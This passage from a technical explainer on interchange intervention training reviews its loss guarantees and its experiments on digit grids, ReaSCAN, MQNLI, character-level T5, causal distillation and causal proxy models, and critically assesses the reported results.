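$$\sigma(-0.05) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.05}} = 0.4875$$

The label is true, so the loss is −ln 0.4875, or about 0.718. Its derivative with respect to the score is 0.4875 − 1 = −0.5125. To reduce the loss, each weight changes by 0.1 × 0.5125 = 0.05125 times the derivative of the score with respect to that weight.

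- The bias has an effect of 1, so it rises from −1 to −0.9488.
- The output weight on H₁ multiplies 0.45, so it rises by 0.05125 × 0.45, to 1.0231.
- The output weight on H₂ multiplies 0.5, so it rises by 0.05125 × 0.5, to 1.0256.
- H₁ comes from the source, where p is 1 and q is 0. Its weight on p rises from 0.45 to 0.5012, and its weight on q stays at 0.05.
- H₂ comes from the base, where p is 0 and q is 1. Its weight on q rises from 0.5 to 0.5512, and its weight on p stays at 0.05.

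The updated network is

$$H_1 = 0.5012\,p + 0.05\,q, \qquad H_2 = 0.05\,p + 0.5512\,q$$

$$z = 1.0231\,H_1 + 1.0256\,H_2 - 0.9488$$

The six tests that the network previously failed now all have positive scores. The tests where the answer should be false still have negative scores, with the closest to zero at about −0.28, so IIA is 100 per cent and the network still gives correct answers on ordinary inputs.

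Two details in the paper's description of the example do not fit its own numbers. The paper codes false as −1, but with that coding the update would also have changed the weights of 0.05, which stay the same. It also lists the new weights of H₂ in the opposite order, which would make the network output true on (true, false).

In this example, the source run and the base run each train a different hidden unit, because the two units share no weights. Geiger and colleagues also observe that the network is too small for the double update to be visible. In a deeper network, both units would usually depend on the same earlier layers, which would receive both corrections.

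After the update, each hidden unit still receives a contribution of 0.05 from the other unit's input, which caused the earlier failures. The scores for true now clear the threshold by enough that this contribution no longer causes failures. A network can therefore reach perfect IIA with some mixing of variables inside the sites, as long as the mixing never changes an output.

The example also does not establish that the network needed IIT. One ordinary training step of the same size on the input (true, true) also raises IIA to 100 per cent, although it increases the unwanted weights from 0.05 to about 0.099. The example shows how an IIT update works, but larger experiments are needed to show whether IIT achieves something that ordinary training does not.

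### States that no input produces

The swap used for the update puts the "and" network in a state that no ordinary input produces. So do all swaps between two different inputs, which make up 24 of the 32 tests.

Much of the difference between IIT and ordinary training comes from these mixed states, which ordinary examples never produce. The task loss doesn't directly constrain what the network does in them, but IIT gives each one a label. In the target model, V₁ = true and V₂ = true is a normal combination with a definite answer, even when the two values come from different inputs. IIT pushes the network to give the same answer in its own mixed state. A separate problem for the test is whether a network's behaviour in unnatural states is good evidence of how it normally works.

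### What a loss of zero proves

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero, the target model is a causal abstraction of the network. The proof assumes that the loss function is never negative and is zero only when the network's output, translated by κ, equals the label. If the loss summed over all pairs b and s is zero, then every term must be zero, because none is negative. So the network's translated output after the swap equals the target model's for every b and s, which is the definition of causal abstraction for the variable V.

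The argument for the guarantee is short because the loss is built from the definition. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) restate the guarantee and warn that IIT will also align a network with an incorrect causal model.

The sum in the proof also runs over every pair of inputs, so a loss of zero on a sample proves agreement only on that sample. Zero loss on the million MQNLI pairs would leave unchecked more than 99.999 per cent of the possible pairs in the training set, as well as every pair involving a new sentence. Agreement on those pairs depends on generalisation, which researchers have to measure on held-out pairs, as they would for any other trained behaviour.

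### One variable at a time

The proof covers swaps of a single variable, in a reduced target model that folds the other intermediate variables into its remaining equations. If the losses for V₁ and V₂ are both zero, each variable's reduced model is an abstraction of the network. The full model may still not be one, because neither loss includes swapping V₁ and V₂ together, with values taken from different source inputs.

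A counterexample needs only two inputs. Let the target model copy x into V₁ and y into V₂, and output V₁ + V₂. Suppose that a network copies x into H₁ and y into H₂, but also has a direct path from the inputs to the output, and computes

$$\text{output} = H_1 + H_2 + (H_1 - x)(H_2 - y)$$

On an ordinary input, both brackets are zero and the output is x + y. Swapping only H₁ or only H₂ leaves the other variable's bracket at zero, so the network still matches the target model and has zero loss on every single-variable swap. But if the base is (1, 2) and we set H₁ to 4 from one source and H₂ to 6 from another, the target model gives 10 and the network gives 10 + 3 × 4 = 22.

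This kind of failure cannot happen in the "and" network. Its two hidden units carry everything that reaches the output, so a joint swap produces a pair of hidden values that some single swap also produces. The failure arises when information can bypass the sites, as it usually can in a large network.

Testing joint swaps requires a broader set of interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines interchange interventions on any number of separate groups of variables, with each group taking its values from its own source. The pyvene library can perform such swaps in a single run. Adding these swaps to the loss would penalise the network in the counterexample, but there would be many more combinations to sample.

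Keeping a separate loss for each variable is useful because, as Esponera and Cinà point out, it shows which components of the target model the network has captured.

### Abstraction without zero loss

With cross-entropy and a single correct label, the loss never reaches zero, because a network with finite scores assigns some probability to every wrong label. The probability of the correct label is therefore below 1, and its negative logarithm is above zero. Training can bring the loss closer to zero by making the scores more extreme, but the proof's premise of zero loss never holds exactly.

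The conclusion can still hold when the loss is well above zero, because causal abstraction requires only the right label, and a network can give that label without assigning it a high probability. Geiger and colleagues consider this desirable, since they do not expect training to minimise the loss completely. After its update, the "and" network matches the target model on all 32 tests, even though its losses on them range from about 0.33 to 0.63. On the pair used for training, the loss falls only from 0.718 to 0.631.

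If the cross-entropy loss on a test is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the correct label has a probability above one half, so no other label can have a higher score. A network whose loss is below ln 2 on every pair therefore satisfies the definition exactly for the variable being swapped. Before the update, the "and" network had a loss of exactly ln 2 on its four ties and 0.718 on its other two failures. Afterwards, all 32 losses were below ln 2.

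The same reasoning gives a guarantee about averages, which are what researchers normally monitor. Each failed test contributes at least ln 2 to the total. If m is the mean loss over some set of pairs, then on that set

$$\mathrm{IIA} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{m}{\ln 2}$$

If the mean loss is 0.01, for example, at most about 1.4 per cent of the swaps failed. The mean doesn't show which ones failed, and the failures may all involve the same few values of a variable.

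## Placing each causal variable in the network: the first experiments

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues looked for each variable's site in trained networks. With IIT, researchers must choose the sites before training, and training cannot correct a bad choice because it changes only the weights.

The three experiments that Geiger and colleagues published with the method in 2022 are an early test of whether people can make this decision well. They cover image recognition, navigation and the logic of sentences. The researchers compared IIT with standard training, which uses only inputs and correct answers, and with two other ways of using the target model:

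- *Multi-task training* attaches a small linear classifier to each site and trains it to predict the variable's value. Its errors also adjust the network's weights. This puts the value into the site, but it doesn't make the later layers use it.
- *Data augmentation* cuts a piece out of one input, pastes it into another, and labels the result with the target model. It resembles an interchange intervention, except that the exchange happens in the inputs.

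Both baselines draw on the same target model as IIT, so an advantage over them can't come simply from knowing more about the task.

### Four digits and a pointer

*Pointer Value Retrieval* (Zhang, Raghu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the image task. Each input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to one of the other three. A pointer of 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The answer is the selected digit. If the grid has 5 and 8 in the top row and 2 and 1 in the bottom row, the pointer 5 selects the bottom-left digit, so the answer is 2.

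The training images never have a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 in the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 in the bottom right. The test images have only those digits in those positions. Every digit and every pointer value still appears somewhere in training, so a network that had learned the rule could pass the test.

Zhang and colleagues trained two standard image-recognition networks on this split. Both reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images but scored below chance on the test images. In training, a pointer of 0 never appeared with an answer of 1, 2 or 3. The networks learned this pattern, so when tested with a pointer of 0, they gave very low scores to the only answers that could be right. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) studied a related case mathematically, in which one input feature stays constant throughout training.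 They suggested that ordinary training tends to favour functions that combine few inputs at a time, which would make such failures a general tendency.

The target model of Geiger and colleagues has one variable for each digit: Y_TL, Y_TR, Y_BL and Y_BR, named after the four positions. It takes their values from the dataset's labels, so it contains no account of how to recognise handwriting. Its output is

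$$O = \begin{cases} Y_{TR} & \text{if } Y_{TL} \in \{0,1,2,3\} \\ Y_{BL} & \text{if } Y_{TL} \in \{4,5,6\} \\ Y_{BR} & \text{if } Y_{TL} \in \{7,8,9\} \end{cases}$$

The network was ResNet18, an image-recognition network built from convolutions, which apply the same small filters across an image. The researchers divided the layer after the first max-pooling step into quadrants and used each quadrant as the site for the digit in the same position in the input image.

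| Training | Behavioural accuracy, training | Behavioural accuracy, test | IIA, training | IIA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 99.64% | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.60% | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |
| IIT without typing | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |

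(The last row leaves out swaps between different positions, which the next part explains.)

Multi-task training alone had no effect on the test score, which fits the earlier finding that labels on internal values do not determine how a network uses those values. It improved the score when combined with IIT.

IIT's lead over data augmentation was much smaller, at three percentage points in behaviour and slightly less in IIA. The paper gives a single figure for each method, with no spread across repeated runs, so a gap of this size is weak evidence that swapping internal states works better than swapping pieces of the image.

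In this network the two operations are also nearly the same. ResNet18 applies only one convolution before the chosen layer, so each quadrant holds a filtered version of the picture and not yet a recognised digit. This helps explain why even the standard network had an IIA of 88.80 per cent on training images. Geiger and colleagues attribute that score to the convolutions, which keep information from each part of an image in the corresponding part of the layer. The results show that the IIT network applies the pointer rule to whatever comes from each quadrant, but not that it has a compact internal variable with the value "7".

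### Moving a value between positions

The four digit variables all take values from 0 to 9, so Geiger and colleagues treated them as having the same type. In typed IIT, a value can move from one variable's site in the source to a different variable's site in the base. For two variables V and V′ of the same type, the operation is

$$\mathrm{TypedIntInv}(M, b, s, V, V') = M_{V' \leftarrow V(s)}(b)$$

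For example, the bottom-left digit of one image can replace the top-right digit of another. The target model supplies the label as before.

Without typing, the network failed the test almost completely because of how the researchers split the data. A swap within one position can only bring in a digit that the training images already show in that position. The top-right site never receives a 1, 2 or 3, so the swaps still never pair a pointer of 0 with those answers, and they repeat the misleading pattern in the training data.

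Typed swaps break the pattern because they can move a digit to a new position. For example, a 2 from the bottom left of one training image can go into the top right of another, and if the second image's pointer is 0, the label is 2. If all ten digits are equally common, a quarter of typed swaps put a digit in a position where it never appears in the training images, and in about 8 per cent of typed swaps the pointer also selects that digit. Data augmentation moves quadrants between random positions, so it produces these missing combinations at the same rate. This is probably why it did almost as well as typed IIT, while untyped IIT did no better than standard training.

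By a similar count, a network that answered correctly whenever the selected digit was in a position allowed in training, and failed otherwise, would have an IIA of about 92 per cent on training images and 17 per cent on test images under typed swaps. The standard network scored 88.80 and 20.60 per cent, so its test IIA is little evidence that it handled any of the missing combinations.

The untyped network's test IIA of 16.88 per cent also matches this count, but its training IIA of 99.47 per cent is too high to match. The researchers probably computed the training figure using only the same-position swaps used in training. If so, the drop in IIA is partly due to a change in the kind of swap, and the behavioural accuracy of 0.09 per cent is the clearer sign of failure.

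Typing adds the assumptions that the researcher knows which variables are interchangeable, and that their sites have the same size and can represent values in the same way. The second assumption is easy to meet in an early convolutional layer, because the same filters process all four pictures.

### Commands in a grid world

The navigation task gives a network a written command, such as "push the small red circle hesitantly", and a six-by-six grid containing an agent and several shapes. The network must produce the sequence of actions that carries out the command. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) built the dataset, *ReaSCAN*, because an earlier one, gSCAN, often didn't require a network to understand the whole command. In gSCAN's test of the new phrase "yellow square", for instance, only 62.7 per cent of the examples required both the colour and the shape to find the target.

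ReaSCAN adds commands with relative clauses, such as "the square that is in the same column as a blue cylinder", and harder distractors. Geiger and colleagues left out the relative clauses. In the simple commands that remain, word order carries no information the network needs, so their experiment tests whether a network can recombine familiar properties and movements, not whether it follows the structure of a sentence.

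The target model reads the size, colour and shape from the command, finds the matching object in the grid, computes how many rows and columns separate the agent from it, and produces the actions. Five of the intermediate variables have sites in the network. A recurrent encoder reads the command and produces 75 numbers at the noun; 25 are the site for size, 25 for colour and 25 for shape. A second recurrent network, the decoder, produces the actions. It starts from a state of 100 numbers, half of which are the site for the row distance and half for the column distance. The positions of the agent and the target have no sites.

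In an ordinary test, this kind of network does well on simple commands: Wu and colleagues report 93.64 per cent. Geiger and colleagues made four harder tests, each of which withholds something from training:

- *Novel colour* withholds commands that mention a yellow square. Training includes yellow circles and red squares.
- *Novel size* withholds commands that mention a small cylinder. Training includes big cylinders and small squares.
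- *Novel direction* withholds targets to the south-west of the agent. The agent starts out facing east, so it has to turn left three times to reach them.
- *Novel length* withholds all sequences of more than ten actions. The test requires 11, 12 or 13.

An answer counts as correct only if the whole action sequence is right. The table gives the average over three runs, with the spread in brackets.

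| Test | Standard | Multi-task | IIT | IIT and multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural accuracy (%)** | | | | |
| Novel colour | 55.98 (6.31) | 76.91 (5.02) | 74.12 (6.00) | 80.37 (0.88) |
| Novel size | 41.67 (6.24) | 39.46 (7.68) | 65.65 (4.26) | 74.84 (0.04) |
| Novel direction | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.26 (0.14) | 14.72 (3.54) |
| Novel length | 5.72 (3.44) | 9.05 (5.28) | 10.20 (6.08) | 25.82 (0.37) |
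| **IIA (%)** | | | | |
| Novel colour | 44.26 (2.76) | 68.42 (0.20) | 70.63 (9.33) | 70.73 (6.86) |
| Novel size | 35.57 (2.64) | 45.83 (2.45) | 65.18 (2.84) | 75.34 (0.91) |
| Novel direction | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 5.24 (3.07) | 11.79 (2.57) |
| Novel length | 0.30 (0.21) | 0.19 (0.05) | 4.75 (2.06) | 8.49 (1.53) |

IIT alone clearly beat multi-task training only on novel size. It was slightly behind on novel colour, but by less than the spread between runs. On novel length it was ahead by about one point, which is too little to support Geiger and colleagues' claim of a win for IIT, given spreads of five and six points. On novel direction it got about one answer in 400 right.

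The combination of IIT and multi-task training had the highest average on every test. Its advantage is most striking on the novel direction test, where each method alone achieved little. The combined network still failed on about 85 per cent of the south-west targets and 74 per cent of the long sequences.

As in the digit task, swaps can create the combinations that training withholds. If the base command mentions a red square and the source a yellow circle, swapping the colour gives the network a yellow square to find. Swaps should do the same for directions. If the base target is to the north-west and the source target to the south-east, swapping only the row distance gives a target to the south-west, with a label that includes three left turns. The swaps could therefore have supplied the missing labels, but IIT alone still failed. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but one possible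 reason is that the decoder has access to the command and the grid at every step, so it can find the target without using the distance sites.

Behavioural accuracy and IIA also diverged on the harder tests. On the novel-length test, the combined network gave the right answer on 25.82 per cent of ordinary inputs but matched the target model on only 8.49 per cent of swaps. At least some of its improvement must have come from something other than the target model's structure.

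The ReaSCAN results include no data-augmentation baseline. Augmentation came closest to matching IIT on the digit task, and on ReaSCAN it could have put the word "yellow" into commands about squares. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether exchanging internal states has any advantage over exchanging words in the commands.

### A relation between two phrases in BERT

The third experiment returned to MQNLI, the artificial dataset on which BERT had reached 88.5 per cent with ordinary training. The test is hard but fair, because the training set contains just enough information for a simple symbolic learner to solve it. A standard recurrent network scored 46.3 per cent, and a network whose wiring followed the structure of the task scored 80.2 per cent. Geiger and colleagues had found in 2021 that BERT partly represented the relations between corresponding phrases. They now predicted that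 a BERT trained to represent one of these relations fully would solve the task.

The target model has one intermediate variable, which holds the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases, including their objects. For example, the sentences might be "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". Happily eating some stale bread entails eating some bread, so the variable's value is "entails". The output rule combines this value with the subjects and the negation to give "contradiction".

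BERT has 12 layers, and each one produces 768 numbers for every word. The researchers used all 768 numbers for the verb of the first sentence as the site, and tried layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. For augmentation, they replaced the verb phrases in one pair of sentences with those from another pair.

Geiger and colleagues present the results as a chart:

| Training | Behavioural accuracy | IIA |
|---|---|---|
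| IIT, site in the first few layers | Lower | Not given in words |
| IIT, site in layer 6 or later | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Data augmentation | Perfect | Very low |

From layer 6 onwards, adding multi-task training to IIT again gave the best results. But IIT had no advantage over augmentation in ordinary accuracy, so the case for IIT on this task depends on IIA. Geiger and colleagues consider the lack of an advantage unsurprising, because augmented examples remove the difference between training and test data.

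The researchers conclude from the augmented network's low IIA that IIT is necessary for a model that is both accurate and interpretable. The result supports a narrower claim, because a low IIA is evidence only that the relation is not stored at the site tested. That was the site where IIT had trained the other network to store the relation, and augmented training does not favour it. To support the broader claim, they would have had to search the augmented network for a better site, as they had done with ordinary BERT in 2021. The digit task avoids most of this problem because convolutions tie each picture to its own quadrant under every kind of training. On that task, the augmented network had a test IIA of 92.00 per cent.

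### Letters inside word pieces

Typed swaps helped with a known weakness of language models. Most read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token is just an entry in a list that doesn't indicate its spelling. This makes tasks like spelling "stressed" backwards difficult. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, used IIT to give each letter a place inside the model.

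The target model for reversing a string has one variable per character and outputs the characters in reverse order. These variables all share a type, so a swap can move a character to a different position. For example, if the base is "abc" and the source is "def", a swap can put the first character of the source in the third position of the base, and the label becomes "dba". Swaps that always kept the same position would train the network to represent each character together with its position, but the tasks need a representation of the character alone.

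The network was T5-small, a pretrained language model that represents each token with 512 numbers. In the first encoder layer, Huang and colleagues divided 256 of these numbers into 16 slots of 16 numbers each. The first slot holds the token's first character, the second slot its second character, and so on. No token has more than 16 characters. The other 256 numbers are free to represent anything else about the token. In most of the tasks, one training example could swap up to eight characters at once.

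The experiments used six tasks: reversing a string, converting units by moving the decimal point, unscrambling a word, correcting a misspelled word on its own, correcting one in context, and solving a word search. In the word search, the model gets a definition and a row of letters, and has to find the word that fits the definition, spelled backwards in the row.

Five of the tasks include a test on tokens that never appeared in training. The model hasn't learned which letters such a token contains, so Huang and colleagues supplied them through the slots. For each letter, they averaged each of the 16 numbers over 2,000 training examples. At test time, they replaced the unknown token with familiar ones and overwrote the slots with the averages for the right letters.

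The table gives the accuracy on unseen tokens. The last column shows the best of the models that read their input character by character.

| Task | T5-small | T5-small with IIT | Best character-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.25% | 28.01% | 99.09% |
| Unit conversion | 65.00% | 67.65% | 86.63% |
| Unscrambling | 2.91% | 72.63% | 74.71% |
| Spelling, single word | 63.21% | 63.91% | 82.08% |
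| Word search | 24.07% | 61.27% | 85.74% |

IIT raised accuracy by about 28 points on average, but nearly all of the gain came from three of the five tasks. The comparison with plain T5-small is also uneven, because the IIT model received the spelling of each unknown token and the plain model did not. The character-reading models also receive the letters, so they are a fairer comparison, and they scored highest on all five tests.

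The procedure is still good evidence that the slots hold the letters in a form the rest of the network can use. Although an average vector comes from no single input, the later layers could unscramble 72.63 per cent of the words from a row of these vectors. A plot of the slots' contents also supports this, because examples of the same letter cluster together regardless of their position in the word. The same plot for the plain model shows no such clusters.

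The reversal results also show that much of the remaining difficulty was in producing the output. When the network generated it one character at a time, IIT raised accuracy on unseen tokens from 5.73 to 87.72 per cent.

IIT did best on tasks that require both spelling and meaning. For example, the misspelling "actuall" could stand for "actual" or "actually", and only the context shows which is meant. On errors of this kind, T5-small with IIT scored 46.55 per cent, against 36.59 without IIT and 45.26 for the best character-reading model. In the hardest word search, which used overlapping words and reworded definitions, T5-small scored 64.82 per cent with IIT and 64.13 without it, so IIT added little. The best character-reading model scored 57.52. GPT-3, a far larger model that learned the task only from examples in its prompt, scored 78.40 per cent on the context-dependent spelling errors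 but only 47.14 on the hardest word search.

Training with IIT took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training of the same model. The finished model costs no more to run.

### Which sites worked

Researchers did not always choose the right site at first. In early trials on the digit task, Geiger and colleagues found that each quadrant had to lie directly above its own image, and that sites closer to the output were ineffective. In BERT, the poor sites were instead in the first few layers. For ReaSCAN, they write that a variable could ideally go into any hidden state, but that in practice the choice substantially affected performance and generalisation. They give no figures for the alternatives they tried.

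These findings fit a simple explanation, although none of the experiments tested it directly. A site has to come late enough for the network to have computed the variable, but early enough that the variable is still separate from the rest of the calculation. In a convolutional network, units in later layers respond to larger parts of the image, until all four digits are mixed together and no quadrant represents just one. In BERT, the relation between two verb phrases depends on words from both sentences, and the network takes several layers to combine that information at the position of one verb.

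The letters of a token depend on that token alone, so the variables for them can go in the first layer. Huang and colleagues recommend early layers for tasks that involve meaning, because later layers must compute which word the letters form. For mechanical tasks like reversal, they found that the choice of encoder layer mattered less, since the decoder can perform the whole task.

Within a suitable layer, the exact choice of units may matter much less. Before training, the blocks of 25 units in a recurrent network's state are interchangeable, so training can put the colour in any of them. This isn't true of a convolutional layer, where the wiring already determines which part of the picture each unit can respond to.

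Knowledge of the architecture can therefore rule out many sites, but the 2022 experiments still relied on trial and error to choose among the rest. This was manageable in BERT, where there were only one variable and six layers to try. With five variables and six candidate layers for each, there would be 7,776 alignments, and testing each requires training a new network.

Examining an ordinary trained network first might save effort. In a talk about these experiments, *Inducing Interpretable Causal Structures in Neural Networks*, Potts (2022) listed as an open question whether probes could help find useful places to intervene. More recent work confirms that depth matters in networks trained without IIT. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) swapped internal states between examples at every layer of five trained language models. In layers 0 to 2, the swap never made the output follow the source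 example. At the best layer, it did so in 92 to 98 per cent of cases for the models with more than 160 million parameters.

Choosing sites is still partly manual. In the pyvene library, Wu and colleagues demonstrate IIT with a layer number that the user enters. *PLOT* (2026) introduces a way to locate the sites of causal variables in trained networks. Other methods learn the alignment instead of fixing it in advance.

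## Where the counterfactual answers come from

An ordinary dataset gives the right answer for each input. IIT also needs the right answer for every swap. The dataset doesn't contain that answer because a swap mixes two inputs. In the first experiments, a short program supplied it. Later work has used a larger network, edited texts and a medical simulator. The source of the answers determines which tasks IIT can handle, and each source requires an assumption that training doesn't check.

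| Source of the answer | Where it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | Tasks with known rules | The rules are right, and the variables' values are known for each training input |
| Larger network | Any task the larger network performs | Its behaviour after a swap is worth copying |
| Edited texts | Concepts that a writer can change | The edit changes one concept and nothing else |
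| Expert's simulator | Well-studied systems | The simulator describes the real system |

### A program written by hand

A program gives exact answers and takes almost no compute to run, so it can label as many pairs as training needs, including combinations that never occur in the data.

However, a program that can compute the correct answer for every swap can usually solve the task without a neural network, as with adding three digits. The program is more useful when it covers only part of the task. In the digit-grid experiment, for example, the program contained the pointer rule, and the network recognized the handwriting.

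Many tasks have no agreed rule for combining their parts into an answer. For example, a restaurant review may praise the food and complain about the service, but no standard formula turns those two opinions into a star rating. IIT could train a network to follow an invented rule, but that rule might not match how reviewers actually rate restaurants.

### A larger network as the target

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The usual method compares their outputs on the same input and sometimes their internal states. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) objected that matching internal states may train the student to copy features of the teacher that have no effect on its output. They added a loss that compares the two networks after corresponding swaps of internal states.

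In their example, the base is "I ate some ___" and the source is "The water ___ solid". In both networks, the swap replaces the internal state at the base's second word, "ate", with the state at "water". The teacher then predicts "pizza" for the blank in the base and the student predicts "salad", so training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's. The teacher's output serves as the label even though no rule of English determines the right word after this swap.

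Write 𝒮 for the student, 𝒯 for the teacher, V for a set of student units and Π(V) for the corresponding teacher units. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{swap}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{S}, b, s, V),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{T}, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

where CE is a smoothed cross-entropy that compares the networks' full output distributions. Only the student's weights change. Training adds this loss to the three standard ones, which reward the student for predicting the missing word, matching the teacher's output, and matching its final internal states.

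The formula resembles the IIT loss, but the roles are reversed. In IIT, the target model summarises the network being trained. Here, the network being trained is meant to summarise its teacher, because it has fewer layers. But this summary is itself a neural network, so the method lacks the small, readable target model that made IIT attractive for interpretability.

The teacher was BERT with 12 layers, and the students had 6 or 3. Wu and colleagues tried three alignments:

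- *Full* pairs every student layer with a block of teacher layers. The formula in the paper gives blocks of four, which fits only the three-layer student. The six-layer student presumably used blocks of two.
- *Middle* pairs only the middle layers, which for the six-layer student means layer 3 with the teacher's layer 6.
- *Late* pairs the student's first two layers with the teacher's layers 10 and 11.

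Each training step swaps the states at 30 per cent of the word positions in one of the aligned student layers. The other positions still carry information from the base input.

The students learned from WikiText, which has about 0.1 billion tokens, compared with 3.3 billion for BERT. The table gives the results for six layers, with the spread between runs in brackets. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts missing words, so lower is better. GLUE is an average over several language-understanding tests, and SQuAD is a question-answering test.

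| Training | Perplexity | GLUE | SQuAD exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 15.69 (1.51) | 75.80 (0.42) | 70.23 (0.75) |
| Middle | 14.32 (0.12) | 76.71 (0.47) | 71.93 (0.31) |
| Late | 14.93 (0.23) | 76.80 (0.34) | 71.47 (0.28) |
| Full | 13.59 (0.25) | 76.67 (0.21) | 71.96 (0.29) |
| Full, with an extra loss | 13.45 (0.19) | 77.14 (0.37) | 71.94 (0.31) |

(The extra loss compares the networks' final internal states after a swap.)

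The paper's headline gains of 1.77 per cent on GLUE and 2.46 per cent on SQuAD are relative, and equal 1.34 and 1.73 points. Both are well above the spread between runs, so the improvement is probably real, though small. Wu and colleagues also report that their student keeps 97 per cent of the GLUE performance of DistilBERT, an earlier distilled model, with 97 per cent less training data. Swaps contribute little to this result, since the student trained on WikiText by standard distillation keeps 95 per cent.

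Wu and colleagues did not report IIA or any other measure of agreement between student and teacher after swaps. Their results therefore show that the extra loss makes a better language model, but not that the student became a causal abstraction of its teacher. The loss also gives the student more teacher outputs to copy, which might help even if the swaps were arbitrary. I take this possibility seriously because the Late alignment did as well on GLUE as Middle and Full, even though it pairs the start of the student with nearly the end of the teacher, and these are unlikely to perform the same step. A control with deliberately mismatched layers would help show whether the correspondence matters.

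BERT learned from ordinary sentences, so its training did not directly shape its answer when the hidden state for "ate" is replaced with the one for "water". That answer may reflect a stable internal procedure, or it may be an incidental result of BERT's weights. The student learns to copy it either way.

### Reviews with one opinion changed

Another way to get a counterfactual answer is to edit the input and see how a model responds. Wu and colleagues did this in 2022 to explain a black box, a trained model whose internal states their method doesn't examine. They trained a second network, called a causal proxy model, to predict what the black box would output if one concept in the text were different.

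The counterfactual answers come from CEBaB, a dataset built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited each review to change the opinion on one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise), which brought the total to 15,089 texts. For example, "Great food, poor and very snobbish service" became "Great food, very good service". The black-box models predict a rating from one to five stars. A model's prediction for the edited review is the answer that the proxy should predict from the original.

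The proxy starts as a copy of the black box, and one loss keeps their outputs on unedited reviews close. The two variants differ in how the proxy receives the change:

- The *input-token* variant adds a new token to the original review that stands for the change, such as "service becomes positive".
- The *hidden-state* variant uses an interchange intervention. The proxy reads the original review, but its site for service takes the value it has on some other review with positive service.

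For a concept C with site H, the loss for the hidden-state variant is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HI}} = \mathrm{CE}\Big(N(\tilde{b}),\; P_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b)\Big)$$

where N is the black box, P is the proxy, b is the original review, b̃ is its edited version, and s is the other review. The source s only has to express the new value of C and may differ from b in everything else. The swap is the proxy's only information about the change, so training pushes it to store the opinion on service in the service site. In BERT, each concept has 192 of the 768 numbers at the first position in layer 10, so the four sites fill that position completely. Following the advice from the first IIT experiments, the researchers also added multi-task training.

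Edited reviews are expensive, so Wu and colleagues also tried using unedited ones. For each original review, they looked for another with the same labels on three concepts and a different label on the fourth. This gave 74,574 training pairs, compared with 19,684 from the human-written edits.

The sampled pairs are much less precise. In one, the first review is "food was decent but not great" and its partner praises "good service and wonderful food". The service label changes as intended, but the opinion of the food also becomes stronger. Each concept can only be labelled positive, negative or unknown, which is too coarse to rule this out.

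### How well the proxies predict

The researchers evaluated each proxy by comparing two changes in the five output scores. The true effect of an edit is N(b̃) − N(b), and the hidden-state proxy's estimate is P(b) after the swap, minus N(b). The error is the average distance between the true and estimated effects. The table gives results for four black boxes, with proxies trained on human-written pairs.

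| Black box | Best earlier method | Hidden-state proxy | Proxy without the swap loss | Swaps in the original black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The comparison favours the proxies because the earlier methods had no counterfactual pairs to learn from. But the extra data alone doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers gave the human-written pairs to one of the strongest earlier methods, which predicts the concepts and then the rating from them, its error on BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. Training on swaps accounts for nearly all of the proxy's advantage, as the third and fourth columns show. Leaving out only the multi-task training raised the error by about 0.02.

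The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. The input-token variant on BERT had an error of 0.63 with sampled pairs and 0.45 with human-written pairs, even though there were almost four times as many sampled pairs.

A more direct method is to rewrite the review and run the black box on the result, without a proxy. The researchers tried this using GPT-3 to rewrite the text. With human-written examples in the prompt, the errors were 0.48 for RoBERTa, 0.43 for GPT-2 and 0.49 for the LSTM. The hidden-state proxy was slightly better for RoBERTa and GPT-2 and worse for the LSTM. Wu and colleagues point out that calling GPT-3 for every explanation is slow and expensive. But language models have improved greatly since then, so rewriting the text is probably a stronger alternative now.

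### Whether the proxy explains the original

The proxy can predict how the black box would respond if the opinion on service changed. It doesn't show which internal steps of the black box produce that response, because the researchers ran the black box only on whole texts during training and never required its internal states to match the proxy's.

The last column of the table is evidence that the proxy and the original black box have different internal states. It shows the results of making the same swaps at the same sites in the original. The estimates were no better than those of the best earlier methods, and often worse. The original therefore doesn't store the concepts at these sites in a form that swaps can transfer. The proxy started with the original's weights and acquired this structure during training.

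The input-token variant predicts the effects on BERT as well as the hidden-state variant does, with an error of 0.45, but it has no designated site for any concept. This also shows that two networks with different internal arrangements can predict the same black box's behavior equally well.

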